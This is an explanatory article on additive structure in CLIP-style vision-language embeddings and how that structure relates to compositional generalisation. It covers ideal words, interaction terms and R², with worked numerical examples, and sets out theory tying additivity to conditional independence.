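# Additive structure in vision-language embeddings and generalisation to unseen combinations

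## Background: shared embeddings of images and captions, and the problem of unseen combinations

Vision-language embedding models are neural networks that turn images and text into vectors, which are lists of several hundred numbers, so that an image and a caption that fits it have similar vectors. Researchers call these vectors embeddings and the networks that produce them encoders. Engineers use these embeddings to classify images, search picture collections with words, steer image generators and give chat models visual input. The best-known of these models is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021.

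These vectors have additive structure if, for example, the embedding of a red car roughly equals a common vector plus one vector for "red" and one for "car", and the same "red" vector also works for red houses and red bikes. This structure is relevant to an old problem in machine learning, which is that no training set contains every combination of the objects and attributes in it. A model that recognises red cars and blue bikes may still fail to recognise a blue car. Handling such unseen combinations correctly is called compositional generalisation.

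### Contrastive training

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, paired with their accompanying text. They first tried training a network to predict each image's caption word for word, but it learned slowly. Matching whole captions to images is an easier task, and the model learned to recognise objects far more efficiently this way.

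CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each ends in a linear map into a shared space, after which the model divides every vector by its length. All embeddings therefore have length one and lie on a sphere. The inner product of two embeddings equals the cosine of the angle between them, called the cosine similarity. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

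Training proceeds in batches of N image-caption pairs; Radford and colleagues used 32,768. The model computes the cosine sᵢⱼ between every image i and every caption j, which gives N² numbers, of which only N belong to true pairs. It then turns the cosines for image i into probabilities:

P(caption j | image i) = exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ/τ)

The training loss for image i is −log P(caption i | image i). The loss for caption i is −log P(image i | caption i), and training minimises the average of the two. This pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushes those of the N² − N mismatched pairs apart, which is why the loss is called "contrastive".

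The temperature τ, which the model learns during training, controls how much a small difference in cosine affects the captions' probabilities. It started at 0.07, where a caption whose cosine with the image is 0.1 higher than another's is about four times as probable. Radford and colleagues kept it from falling below 0.01, where the same difference makes the caption about 22,000 times as probable.

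The loss requires the vector for a picture of a red car to lie closer to the vector for its own caption than to the vectors for the other 32,767 captions in the batch. Any arrangement of vectors that achieves this is acceptable, because the loss has no term for colours, objects or sums of vectors.

### Captions as classifiers, and linear probes

A trained CLIP model can classify images without further training. The user writes one caption per class, such as "A photo of a car." and "A photo of a bike.", embeds the captions, and assigns each image to the class whose caption embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. This is a linear classifier, because the score of a class is the inner product of the image embedding with a fixed weight vector, which comes from the text encoder. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of 1,000 object classes, the best CLIP model reached 76.2%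 accuracy this way, matching the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures.

This procedure is called zero-shot classification, a name that can easily mislead. Radford and colleagues used it for tests on datasets that the model had not trained on, and noted that computer vision usually uses it for unseen object categories. So when a model correctly classifies a red car in a zero-shot test, its training data may have contained many red cars or none.

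A linear probe has the same form as a caption classifier but gets its weights from labelled examples. To classify colour, for instance, the experimenter freezes the encoder, embeds images whose colour is known, and fits one weight vector per colour. On average, caption classifiers did about as well as probes fitted on four labelled examples per class. On most datasets they scored 10 to 25 percentage points lower than probes fitted on all the available labels, so the embeddings contain information that the caption classifiers don't use.

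Matching an image to a caption and applying a linear probe both use inner products with the image's embedding. If "blue" shifts the embeddings of cars in one direction and those of bikes in a very different one, a weight vector fitted to detect blue in images of bikes may be of little use for cars.

### Factors, values and the grid

A factor is a way in which inputs vary, such as colour, and a value is one option for it, such as red. Many papers say "concept" for factor. Choosing one value for every factor gives a combination, and all possible combinations together form the grid. Here is a made-up training set for three colours and four objects:

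| | car | bike | house | apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | present | present | absent | present |
| **blue** | absent | present | present | absent |
| **green** | present | absent | present | present |

Every colour and every object occurs in training, yet four of the twelve cells are empty. Larger grids are much harder to fill, because k factors of n values each have n·k values but nᵏ combinations. Six factors of ten values have 60 values and a million combinations. Even two factors produce many combinations if each has many values. In *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement*, Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2024) paired 140 adjectives with the 1,000 object names of ImageNet, which gave 140,000 combinations.

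Web data cover such grids poorly. OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data, so researchers mostly study LAION-400M, an open collection that Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) assembled so that others could train similar models. It holds 400 million image-text pairs from a public web archive. They used an existing CLIP model to remove pairs whose image and text embeddings had a cosine similarity below 0.3.

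In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tabulated which adjectives occur with which nouns in image captions and found that most pairs never occur. Some missing pairs, such as "liquid bed", are harmless because hardly anyone needs to recognise them, but plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" are also rare or missing. Captions leave out much of what is visible, so the images probably cover more combinations than the captions do.

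CLIP models tend to recognise objects less accurately in rare pairings, even when each word is common by itself. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) measured how strongly words are associated in LAION-400M captions using pointwise mutual information, log[p(a,b) / (p(a)·p(b))], which is high when two words share captions more often than their separate frequencies predict. They generated images for 200,000 pairs, each an ImageNet object with an accompanying thing or property, and tested how accurately a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M named the object. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the rarest 5% of pairings than for the most typical 5%, and the correlation between accuracy and mutual information was 0.97. The gap was only slightly smaller for a much larger model.

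Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of the second item onto real ImageNet photographs, and the gap was still 10 points, though the correlation fell to 0.75. This test addresses the concern that the image generator may draw odd pairs badly.

### Two meanings of "unseen"

Papers on this subject use "unseen combination" in two senses. In the strict sense, the combination was absent from the encoder's training data. In the weaker sense, it was absent only from the examples used to train a probe, and the encoder's training data may have included it thousands of times.

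Testing the strict sense takes a lot of work. Abbasi and colleagues generated images for their 140,000 adjective-noun pairs and had people discard those that failed to show the pair. They then searched the captions of four large data sources, including LAION, and dropped every pair whose two words appeared in the same caption, even if the adjective described something else. Finally, they removed images that closely resembled a training image. About 23,000 combinations remained. The tested models included OpenAI's own, whose training data outsiders cannot search, so the combinations are probably new to those models, but this is unproven.

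In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) took two standard collections of captioned photographs and kept the items whose objects had each occurred in a given model's training data, but never all together. They counted an object as present in a training example if the caption named it and an automatic tagger also found it in the image. By that rule, 17 to 44% of the items that tested finding a picture from its caption were new combinations. CLIP models found the right picture among their top ten guesses about as often for these as for familiar combinations, and how often the individual objects appeared in training predicted how well the models did. However, the rule can count a combination as new even when the model has seen it in an image. For example, a training photo of a dog with a frisbee, captioned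 "my dog", does not count as containing the pair, although the image encoder has processed both.

This result is more encouraging than Qu and Xie's, perhaps because the tasks differ. A caption that names several objects gives several clues to the right picture, and any of them can help. In Qu and Xie's test, the model has to name one particular object while a second thing in the image competes for the match.

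The other way to test combinations that are unseen in the strict sense is to train an encoder from scratch on data the experimenters choose. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) did this with object classes and picture styles in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They asked, for instance, whether a CLIP model trained on photographs of cats and dogs and on sketches of cats can recognise sketches of dogs. The experimenters know which combinations are missing, at least as far as they know their own data. The drawback is the smaller scale, since their largest base dataset had about 12 million image-caption pairs, a small fraction of what OpenAI used.

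To test the weaker sense, an experimenter takes a dataset with a complete grid of combinations, fits probes on some cells and tests them on others. The experimenter doesn't need to change the encoder or know its training data, and fitting a linear classifier takes very little compute, so one can repeat the test on dozens of models. For example, in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) fitted one probe per factor on 10% of the combinations and measured average accuracy on held-out combinations.

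Such a test shows something about how the embeddings are arranged. If a colour probe fitted without any blue cars still classifies blue cars correctly, then "blue" affects the embeddings of cars and of other objects in a similar enough way for one classifier to work on both. The result doesn't show whether the encoder would have placed blue cars correctly if it had never trained on them. Failure is in one respect more informative than success, because it can show that the encoder lacks a direction for "blue" that carries over from other objects to cars, even if its training data included many blue cars.

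### From word vectors to whole captions

The hope that meanings might be represented as sums comes from earlier work on word vectors. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe assign each word one fixed vector, based on the words it tends to appear near. In the 2010s researchers noticed that if you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the vector for "woman", the nearest word other than those three is often "queen". It would explain this if the vector for "king" were roughly "royal" plus "man" and the vector for "queen" roughly "royal" plus "woman", since replacing "man" with "woman" would then turn "king" into "queen".

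Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to CLIP in *Linear Spaces of Meanings* and gave reasons not to expect it to carry over. A modern text encoder processes all the words in a caption together, so each can change the effect of the others, and "green" does not add the same vector to every caption. For example, "green house" may well suggest a greenhouse, while "green bike" just means a bike that is green. CLIP's vectors also have unit length, and the sum of two such vectors generally does not. There is even less reason to expect additive structure from an image encoder, whose input is not divided into words.

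Scoring images against captions would take less computation if the embedding of each adjective-noun pair could be approximated by the sum of an adjective vector, a noun vector and a vector common to all pairs. The inner product of an image embedding with a sum is the sum of the inner products, so scoring an image against all 140,000 pairs would require inner products with only the 1,140 adjective and noun vectors and the common vector.

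### Datasets

Nine datasets recur in research on these questions. Photographs from the web or shops are realistic but leave many cells of the grid empty. Computer-generated images can fill every cell, but they look little like the pictures CLIP was trained on.

| Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|
| MIT-States | Web photographs with a noun and an adjective for its state, such as "sliced apple" |
| UT-Zappos | Shop photographs of shoes, with labels for material and type |
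| Waterbirds | Land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds; in training most birds appear on the matching one |
| CelebA | Photographs of celebrities' faces, with labels such as hair colour and gender |
| dSprites | Simple flat shapes that vary in form, size, orientation and position, and in some versions colour |
| Shapes3D | Renderings of one solid in a room, varying in shape, size, viewing angle and the colours of object, wall and floor |
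| MPI3D | Pictures, many of them real photographs, of an object on a robot arm, varying in shape, colour, size, position and camera height |
| PUG | Photorealistic renderings, among them animals of many kinds in many settings |
| CLEVR | Renderings of several simple solids at once, useful for testing binding, that is, which attribute belongs to which object |

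## How an embedding is split into one vector per factor

Trager and colleagues define additive structure for a whole grid of combinations at once. Write a combination as z = (z₁, …, zₖ), where z₁ might be "red" and z₂ "car", and let u(z) be its embedding, for example the vector that CLIP's text encoder gives to "a photo of a red car". The embeddings are additive if there are a common vector u₀ and one vector for every factor value such that

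u(z) = u₀ + u(z₁) + … + u(zₖ)

for every combination in the grid, with the vectors of each factor summing to zero. Three colours and four objects make twelve combinations, whose embeddings would all come from eight vectors: u₀, three for the colours and four for the objects. For a single caption the definition would be empty, since any vector is a sum of three others. It only becomes demanding when the same few vectors have to work for the whole grid.

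### Why each factor's vectors sum to zero

Without the zero-sum condition, many different splits would produce the same embeddings. For example, one could add any vector s to every colour vector and subtract it from every object vector. Each combination has one colour and one object, so s cancels and no embedding changes. But the vector for "red" would change, and a suitable s could turn it into any vector.

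In their 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues proved that two splits of the same embeddings can differ only by cancelling shifts of this kind. Subtracting the embedding of a blue car from that of a red car removes the object vector, so "red minus blue" must be the same in both splits. This holds for every pair of colours, so the two sets of colour vectors differ by a single shift. The same is true of the object vectors, and the shifts must cancel because both splits give the same totals. Requiring each factor's vectors to sum to zero rules out any shift, so only one split remains.

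Each vector is relative to the other values in the grid. If red and blue are the only colours, the vector for blue is minus the vector for red, so the vector for red represents "red rather than blue". Adding green to the grid will usually change u₀ and the vector for red, but the difference between the red and blue vectors stays the same if the larger grid is also exactly additive.

### The parallelogram test

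There is a way to test for additivity without finding the vectors. Embeddings are additive exactly when changing one factor moves the embedding by the same vector, whatever the values of the other factors. For two colours and two objects this means

u(red car) − u(blue car) = u(red bike) − u(blue bike),

so the four embeddings are the corners of a parallelogram. Additive embeddings pass the test because the object vector cancels on each side. Conversely, suppose that a grid passes the test. You can get from any combination to any other by changing one factor at a time, and each step adds a vector that depends only on the factor you change. The embedding you arrive at is therefore the starting point plus one vector per factor.

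Larger grids give other shapes with parallel edges. Three colours and two objects form a triangular prism, in which the triangle of coloured houses is a shifted copy of the triangle of coloured cars. Three factors with two values each form a slanted box. Trager and colleagues plotted CLIP's caption embeddings for several small grids in three dimensions and saw roughly these shapes. One grid had the choice between "a photo of a" and "a picture of a" as a factor. Its prism was squashed because this choice hardly moved the embeddings.

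The grid is additive only if "blue" moves bikes as far as cars, and in the same direction. If it moved bikes twice as far, there would still be a recognisable blue direction, but the four points would form a trapezium. The angles of the parallelogram don't matter, so colour may move the embeddings at right angles to object, which is called cross-factor orthogonality, or at a slant. Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024) write in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions* that additivity involves parallelism but not distances or angles.

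CLIP's embeddings all have length one, so they lie on a sphere. If they were exactly additive, they would form parallelograms with corners on the sphere. The corners of each parallelogram would also lie on the circle where its plane cuts the sphere, and a parallelogram with its corners on a circle must be a rectangle. The embeddings would therefore have cross-factor orthogonality. This need not hold when embeddings are only roughly additive, because a small patch of a sphere is nearly flat, and embeddings that lie close together can nearly form a slanted parallelogram. *Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) uses a spherical version, Geodesically Decomposable Embeddings, which splits the embeddings in a flat space tangent to the sphere and then maps the sums back.

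### Additive embeddings span few dimensions

If factor i has nᵢ values, additive embeddings span at most

1 + Σᵢ (nᵢ − 1)

dimensions. There is one dimension for u₀ and nᵢ − 1 for each factor, whose last vector is minus the sum of its others.

The labels of MIT-States combine 115 adjectives with 245 nouns, which gives 28,175 captions such as "an image of a sliced apple". If their embeddings were additive, 360 vectors would be enough to find the best caption for an image. Each vector would be the average embedding of all captions that contain a given adjective or noun. The vector u₀ isn't needed for this because it adds the same amount to every caption's score and so doesn't affect which caption scores highest. The caption embeddings would span at most 1 + 114 + 244 = 359 dimensions, one fewer than the number of vectors, because the adjective averages and the noun averages have the same mean,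 which is the mean of all the caption embeddings.

The CLIP model in these experiments produces embeddings of 768 numbers. Since 28,175 vectors in no particular arrangement would span all 768 dimensions, exact additivity would be a strong restriction. But a grid of embeddings can span few dimensions without being additive. For example, any four points in a plane span at most two dimensions, but they rarely form the parallelogram that additivity requires.

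Additivity is also linked to an older idea, disentangled representations. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) defines these using groups of transformations. In its example, an object on a small grid can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour. A representation is disentangled if its space splits into independent subspaces, one for each kind of change, and each change affects only its own subspace. It is linearly disentangled if the changes also act as linear maps. Trager and colleagues applied this to swaps of factor values, such as exchanging "rainy" and "sunny" in every caption while leaving "morning" and "evening" alone. They proved that if such swaps act on the embeddings in a linearly disentangled way, the embeddings are additive. The converse holds when additive embeddings span the full 1 + Σ(nᵢ − 1) dimensions. It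 can fail otherwise, for example when the vectors for red, green and blue lie on one line, because linear maps then cannot perform every swap among them.

### The best additive approximation is a set of averages

Real embeddings don't pass the parallelogram test exactly, so researchers look for the additive set that comes closest to them. This means choosing the vectors that minimise the total squared error over the grid:

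E = Σ_z ‖u(z) − u₀ − u(z₁) − … − u(zₖ)‖²

At the minimum, the errors must sum to zero over the whole grid, because otherwise a small change to u₀ would reduce E. Every colour appears equally often in that sum, so the colour vectors cancel, and so do the object vectors. This leaves

u₀ = the average of all the embeddings.

The errors must also sum to zero over the red combinations alone, because otherwise a change to u(red) would reduce E. Each object appears once among the red combinations, so the object vectors cancel again and

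u(red) = the average embedding of everything red − u₀.

The same argument applies to every other value and to any number of factors, so finding the best split requires only averaging, not training. For MIT-States, computing the averages still requires encoding all 28,175 captions once. The split saves work later, when images are compared with the captions.

The cancellation depends on having every combination in the data. If the only red things in the data were cars and apples, the average for "red" would also contain whatever cars and apples have in common, and subtracting u₀ would not remove it. When combinations are missing, the researcher has to solve for all the vectors together by least squares.

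### Ideal words

Trager and colleagues call the vectors for the factor values "ideal words". The ideal word for green is the average effect of "green" across all the captions in the grid, so it depends on which captions the grid contains. It differs from the embedding of the text "green", which is the encoder's output for that one short caption.

Take a small grid with the colours blue, red and green and the objects bike and house. The ideal word for green is

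u(green) = ½ u(green bike) + ½ u(green house) − u₀.

The ambiguous "green house" makes up half of the average in this grid. With more objects, its share falls and the ideal word for "green" moves closer to the plain colour.

Trager and colleagues showed the effect with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that receives its prompt through a CLIP-type text encoder. With the prompt "a photo of a green house", the word "house" influenced the meaning of "green" in the pictures. They then computed ideal words from five colours and four objects. When they gave the generator the sum u₀ + u(green) + u(house), "green" meant only the colour.

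The averages can also weight some objects more than others. When the researchers based "green" on houses alone and amplified it, the pictures looked more like greenhouses. For all these pictures, they used the text encoder's output for every position in the prompt, not the single vector that CLIP compares with images. The pictures therefore illustrate what an ideal word is but don't measure how additive CLIP's embeddings are.

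### Interaction terms

The part of an embedding that the sum fails to reproduce is the interaction term. For a colour c and an object o it is

r(c, o) = u(c, o) − u₀ − u(c) − u(o).

On a grid of two colours and two objects, inserting the averages gives

r(red, car) = ¼ [u(red car) − u(red bike) − u(blue car) + u(blue bike)].

The bracket is zero exactly when the four points form a parallelogram, so the interaction term measures how far they are from forming one. The other three interaction terms are the same vector with a plus or minus sign.

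With three factors, an interaction can involve two of them or all three. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026), which applies the same split to language models, writes a vector as the sum of eight terms: a mean, three single-factor terms, three terms for pairs of factors and one for all three. Statisticians call this analysis of variance (ANOVA). If the factors were colour, object and setting, the colour-object term would contain what is special about red cars on average over all settings. The three-way term would contain anything special about red cars in snow that doesn't follow from any pair of factors. An additive decomposition keeps only the mean and the single-factor terms.

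Interaction terms should be large where words change each other's meaning. Trager and colleagues found that the additive fit was worse for grids containing idioms such as "cold shoulder", "big apple" and "black friday" than for similar grids of ordinary phrases. In the 2024 paper, they also measured the length of the interaction term for adjective-noun pairs in Sentence-T5, a text-only encoder, and found that the pairs with long terms had strongly contextual meanings.

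### R² and a worked example

R² compares the squared length of what the sums miss with the squared spread of the embeddings around their mean:

R² = 1 − Σ_z ‖u(z) − û(z)‖² / Σ_z ‖u(z) − u₀‖²

Here û(z) is the additive approximation. R² is 1 if the grid is exactly additive and 0 if the single-factor vectors explain none of the variation in the embeddings. The made-up embeddings below have only two numbers each, so every step is easy to check.

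| | car | bike | average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | (5, 2) | (1, 2) | (3, 2) |
| **blue** | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | (3, 0) |
| **average** | (4.5, 1) | (1.5, 1) | (3, 1) |

The common vector u₀ is (3, 1). Subtracting it from the row and column averages gives the ideal words:

- red is (0, 1) and blue is (0, −1)
- car is (1.5, 0) and bike is (−1.5, 0)

The sum for a red car is (3, 1) + (0, 1) + (1.5, 0) = (4.5, 2), which misses the true embedding by (0.5, 0). The others work in the same way:

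| Combination | Embedding | Additive approximation | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| red car | (5, 2) | (4.5, 2) | (0.5, 0) |
| red bike | (1, 2) | (1.5, 2) | (−0.5, 0) |
| blue car | (4, 0) | (4.5, 0) | (−0.5, 0) |
| blue bike | (2, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

Every interaction term has length 0.5, so the squared errors add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1. The squared distances of the four embeddings from their mean are 5, 5, 2 and 2, which add up to 14. R² is therefore 1 − 1/14 = 13/14, or about 0.93.

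The object vectors account for 4 × 1.5² = 9 of the total of 14, the colour vectors for 4 × 1² = 4 and the interaction terms for 1. On a full grid these contributions always add up to the total, even if the colour and object vectors are not at right angles, because the products between different terms cancel when summed over the grid.

A high R² can therefore come almost entirely from one factor. Uselis and colleagues constructed a two-factor example with an R² of 0.991 in which the embeddings contained no information about the second factor. Differences in the first factor accounted for almost all the variance. To guard against this, they rescale the embeddings to have the same variance in every direction before computing R².

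R² also tends to be high on small grids. An additive fit to a 2×2 grid has three free vectors to match four embeddings. If the four embeddings were drawn independently from the same normal distribution, with equal variance in every direction, R² would still average 2/3. For such embeddings on a grid of any size, the average is Σ(nᵢ − 1) divided by one less than the number of combinations. For MIT-States this is 358/28,174, or about 0.013. An R² of 0.93 would therefore be remarkable for all the MIT-States captions, but it is much less so for four points.

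A caption gives one embedding per combination, but an image encoder gives many, because pictures of red cars differ in background and viewing angle. If a researcher computes R² over individual pictures, all the variation that the labels leave out counts as error. R² may then be low even if the average embeddings of the combinations are perfectly additive. Pretrained encoders may represent much besides the labelled factors, so Uselis and colleagues (2025) reported R² only for networks they had trained themselves.

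### Predicting a missing combination

The fit above used all four embeddings, including that of the blue bike. Now suppose that the blue bike is missing and has to be predicted from the other three. If the grid is additive, the blue bike completes the parallelogram:

û(blue bike) = u(blue car) + u(red bike) − u(red car) = (4, 0) + (1, 2) − (5, 2) = (0, 0)

The true embedding is (2, 0), so the prediction is off by 2, four times the error in the full fit of the same embeddings. Ignoring the factors and guessing the average of the three known embeddings would be slightly better, with an error of about 1.89.

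The full fit had a small error because it included the blue bike and could spread the misfit evenly over the four cells. Without the blue bike, the additive model has three free vectors for three embeddings, so it matches the red car, the red bike and the blue car perfectly, and the whole departure from a parallelogram becomes error in the prediction for the blue bike. A good fit to a full grid, or a perfect fit to the known part of one, therefore doesn't guarantee a good prediction for a missing combination.

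The size of the problem depends on how much of the grid is known. If only one cell is missing from a grid of n₁ colours and n₂ objects, the least-squares prediction is off by the length of that cell's interaction term in the full grid, multiplied by

n₁n₂ / ((n₁ − 1)(n₂ − 1)).

This factor is 4 for a 2×2 grid, 2 for a 3×4 grid and about 1.01 for a grid the size of MIT-States, so in a large and nearly complete grid, the quality of the fit is a good guide to the quality of the prediction. But most adjective-noun pairs never occur in web captions, so a grid built from captions is mostly empty. If only one parallelogram connects the missing combination to known ones, the prediction error combines four interaction terms, however large the grid is.

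Leaving out combinations is a direct way to test for this. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) describes a procedure that removes one item, fits the additive model to the rest and predicts the removed item's embedding from its attributes. The combination is unseen only in the weaker sense that the additive model was not fitted to it. The paper measures success in three ways: the squared distance between the predicted and true embeddings, their cosine similarity, and whether the true embedding is the one nearest to the prediction.

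These measures can disagree. The prediction for the blue bike, (0, 0), is at a distance of 2 from the true embedding, a larger error than a guess that ignores both factors would give. But the true embedding is still the nearest of the four, with the red bike next at about 2.24, so a search for the nearest embedding would identify the blue bike correctly.

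## Theory: when contrastive training should produce sums

CLIP's training loss has no term for sums, but it converts scores to probabilities with an exponential, which turns sums into products. If a caption's score is a colour part plus an object part, its probability is a colour part times an object part. Probabilities factor this way when colour and object are statistically independent. In 2023, Trager and colleagues used this link to work out which probabilities correspond to additive caption embeddings.

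### Additivity and conditional independence

Write u(x) for the embedding of a caption x, divided by the temperature τ, and v(y) for the embedding of an image y. Dividing by τ resizes the whole grid of captions and doesn't affect whether it is additive. The model is then

log p(x, y) = u(x)·v(y) + c,

where p(x, y) is the probability of caption x and image y occurring together, and the constant c makes all the probabilities sum to 1. If you fix the image and compare captions, this formula gives CLIP's probabilities P(caption | image). If you fix the caption and compare images, it gives P(image | caption).

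Suppose first that the caption embeddings are additive, so that u(red car) = u₀ + u(red) + u(car). Then

log p(red car, y) = [u₀·v(y) + c] + u(red)·v(y) + u(car)·v(y),

and taking exponentials gives a product:

p(red car, y) = q₀(y) · q₁(red, y) · q₂(car, y).

Now take a single image and rescale the probabilities of the captions in the grid so that they sum to 1. The factor q₀(y) is the same for all of them and drops out. The sum of the products over the grid equals the product of the separate sums over colours and objects, so

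p(red, car | y) = p(red | y) · p(car | y).

This is conditional independence given the image. For someone who has seen the image, learning that the caption says "car" doesn't change the probability that it says "red".

The converse uses the interaction term r(red, car). On a grid of two colours and two objects,

4 r(red, car)·v(y) = log [ p(red car | y) · p(blue bike | y) / ( p(red bike | y) · p(blue car | y) ) ].

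The fraction inside the logarithm is called the odds ratio. If colour and object are independent given the image, the odds ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the interaction term is at right angles to v(y). If this holds for enough images that their embeddings span the space (every vector is a weighted sum of them), the interaction term is at right angles to every vector, including itself, so it must be zero. The same argument works for larger grids and more factors. Caption embeddings are therefore additive exactly when the factors are conditionally independent given any image.

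The proof needs the assumption that the image embeddings span the whole space. If they all lay in a plane, an interaction term perpendicular to that plane would not affect any probability, and independence would make the caption embeddings additive only after projection onto the plane. Millions of photographs almost certainly span CLIP's 768 dimensions in the strict sense. But if the image embeddings extend very little in some direction, a large interaction term in that direction hardly changes the probabilities, so the factors can be nearly independent even when the caption embeddings are far from additive.

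### Which factors meet the condition

Factors can be independent given the image even if they are strongly associated overall. "Yellow" and "banana" often appear in the same captions, but a plain photograph of a banana already shows its colour, so being told that the object is a banana adds nothing about the colour.

Exact independence is demanding even here, because it also fixes the probabilities of captions that are obviously wrong. Suppose that a model, given a photo of a red car, assigns 98% to "red" and 99% to "car". Independence then requires these probabilities:

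| | car | bike |
|---|---|---|
| **red** | 97.02% | 0.98% |
| **blue** | 1.98% | 0.02% |

"Blue bike" gets both the colour and the object wrong, so it has to be much less probable than the captions with one mistake. If the model gave it 0.2%, taking the extra probability from "red car", the odds ratio would be about 10 and the embeddings would not be additive. "Red car" would still have 96.8%, and hardly any user would notice the difference.

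Ambiguous images can violate the condition more clearly. A blurred, yellowish-green fruit might be a lemon or a lime. If the model assigns 45% each to "yellow lemon" and "green lime" and 5% each to "green lemon" and "yellow lime", the odds ratio is 81. Some attributes also constrain the object. Hardly anyone writes "sliced car", so that caption may be less probable than the separate probabilities of "sliced" and "car" imply, regardless of the image.

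"Green house" fails to be additive for another reason. A photo of a glass greenhouse makes this caption likely even though "green car" and "red house" both fit the photo badly, so the odds ratio is high. For a photo of a green-painted bungalow, the ratio may be close to 1. The interaction term for "green house" therefore can't be zero, and its inner product with the embeddings of greenhouse photos must be large.

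How often captions occur complicates this account. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, restate an earlier result that the scores which minimise CLIP's loss are

u(x)·v(y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ] + constant.

This is the pointwise mutual information between caption and image, whereas Trager and colleagues' formula has only the logarithm of p(x, y). The formulas differ because frequent captions also appear more often as wrong answers in a training batch. They agree if all captions are equally frequent and all images are equally frequent.

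If they aren't, additivity requires the odds ratio given each image to equal the odds ratio of the captions' overall frequencies, instead of 1. This makes "sliced car" less of a problem, since its rarity can affect both ratios equally. But bananas become a problem, because if colour and object are independent given each image while "yellow banana" is unusually frequent overall, the optimal scores contain an interaction that is the same for every image. Qu and Xie found that web captions pair words very unevenly, so conditional independence alone doesn't guarantee that the optimum of CLIP's loss is additive.

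### When only the ranking matters

A classifier needs to find the most probable caption, not exact probabilities, so Trager and colleagues considered two conditions weaker than conditional independence. An image is mode-disentangled if the most probable value of each factor is the same whatever the values of the other factors. It is order-disentangled if the whole ranking of each factor's values is the same. Conditional independence implies order-disentanglement, which implies mode-disentanglement. The two weaker conditions are equivalent when each factor has only two values, because the most probable value then determines the ranking.

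Their example has two objects and two contexts, with captions such as "a photo of a cow in a desert". Here are made-up scores u·v for a photo of exactly that:

| | meadow | desert | average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **cow** | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| **camel** | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| **average** | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 |

"Cow" scores higher than "camel" in both contexts, and "desert" scores higher than "meadow" for both animals, so the image is mode-disentangled. The scores are not additive, because changing "meadow" to "desert" raises the camel's score by 4 and the cow's by only 2. The additive approximation gives "cow in a desert" 5 + 5.5 − 4 = 6.5 and the other three captions 4.5, 3.5 and 1.5, so "cow in a desert" still has the highest score.

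This always works for mode-disentangled images. The score of "cow" in the additive approximation is its average over the contexts, so if "cow" scores highest in every context, it also has the highest average. Since each factor here has two values, whose ideal words are opposite, two vectors are enough to label the image. The sign of the image's inner product with the first vector gives the animal, and the sign of its inner product with the second gives the context.

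Suppose instead that "camel in a desert" scores 6.5 because the model associates camels strongly with sand. "Camel" now scores higher than "cow" in the desert but lower in the meadow, so the image is no longer mode-disentangled. The original captions give "camel in a desert", but "cow" still has the higher average, 5 to 3.75, so the additive approximation gives "cow in a desert", which is an improvement here. The result for mode-disentangled images guarantees only that the approximation gives the same answer as the original captions, whether or not that answer is right.

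The caption embeddings must be exactly additive if order-disentanglement holds for images drawn from a distribution that covers the whole unit sphere. If the vector from "camel in a meadow" to "cow in a meadow" and the vector from "camel in a desert" to "cow in a desert" pointed in different directions, some image embedding would have a positive inner product with one and a negative inner product with the other. That image would match "cow" better than "camel" in one context and worse in the other, which order-disentanglement rules out, so the two vectors are parallel. By the same argument, the two vectors from meadow to desert are parallel. The four embeddings therefore form a parallelogram, unless they lie on a line. In that case the ranking of the animals would fix the ranking of the contexts, and they wouldn't be separate factors.

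People and models can plausibly rank objects without knowing the context in most cases, but it is much less plausible that they can do so for every point on the sphere, including points far from any photograph. When the range of images is limited, the rankings can agree across that whole range even if the sides of the quadrilateral are only roughly parallel. The result for the full sphere explains why more varied images would push the embeddings towards additivity, but not how close they get.

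### Interaction terms and partial independence

In practice, some factors may be independent and others not. Trager and colleagues (2024) proved a general theorem that matches each kind of conditional independence with a set of interaction terms whose inner products must be zero.

Suppose captions vary in colour, object and setting, and colour and object are independent given the image and the setting. If the image embeddings span the space, the colour-object and three-way interaction terms must be zero, but colour-setting and object-setting terms can remain. The captions for each setting, such as snow or sunset, therefore form an additive grid. These grids need not be parallel, because "red minus blue" may be one vector in snow and another at sunset. Conversely, if the colour-object and three-way terms are zero, colour and object are independent given the image and the setting.

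The theorem also applies to the embeddings of a set of images with one picture for each combination of colour and object. Suppose that, for any two captions, the ratio of their probabilities given a picture is always a factor that depends only on the picture's colour times a factor that depends only on its object. Colour and object then contribute separately to the evidence for one caption over the other, and the image embeddings are additive, provided that the differences between caption embeddings span the space. The converse holds here too.

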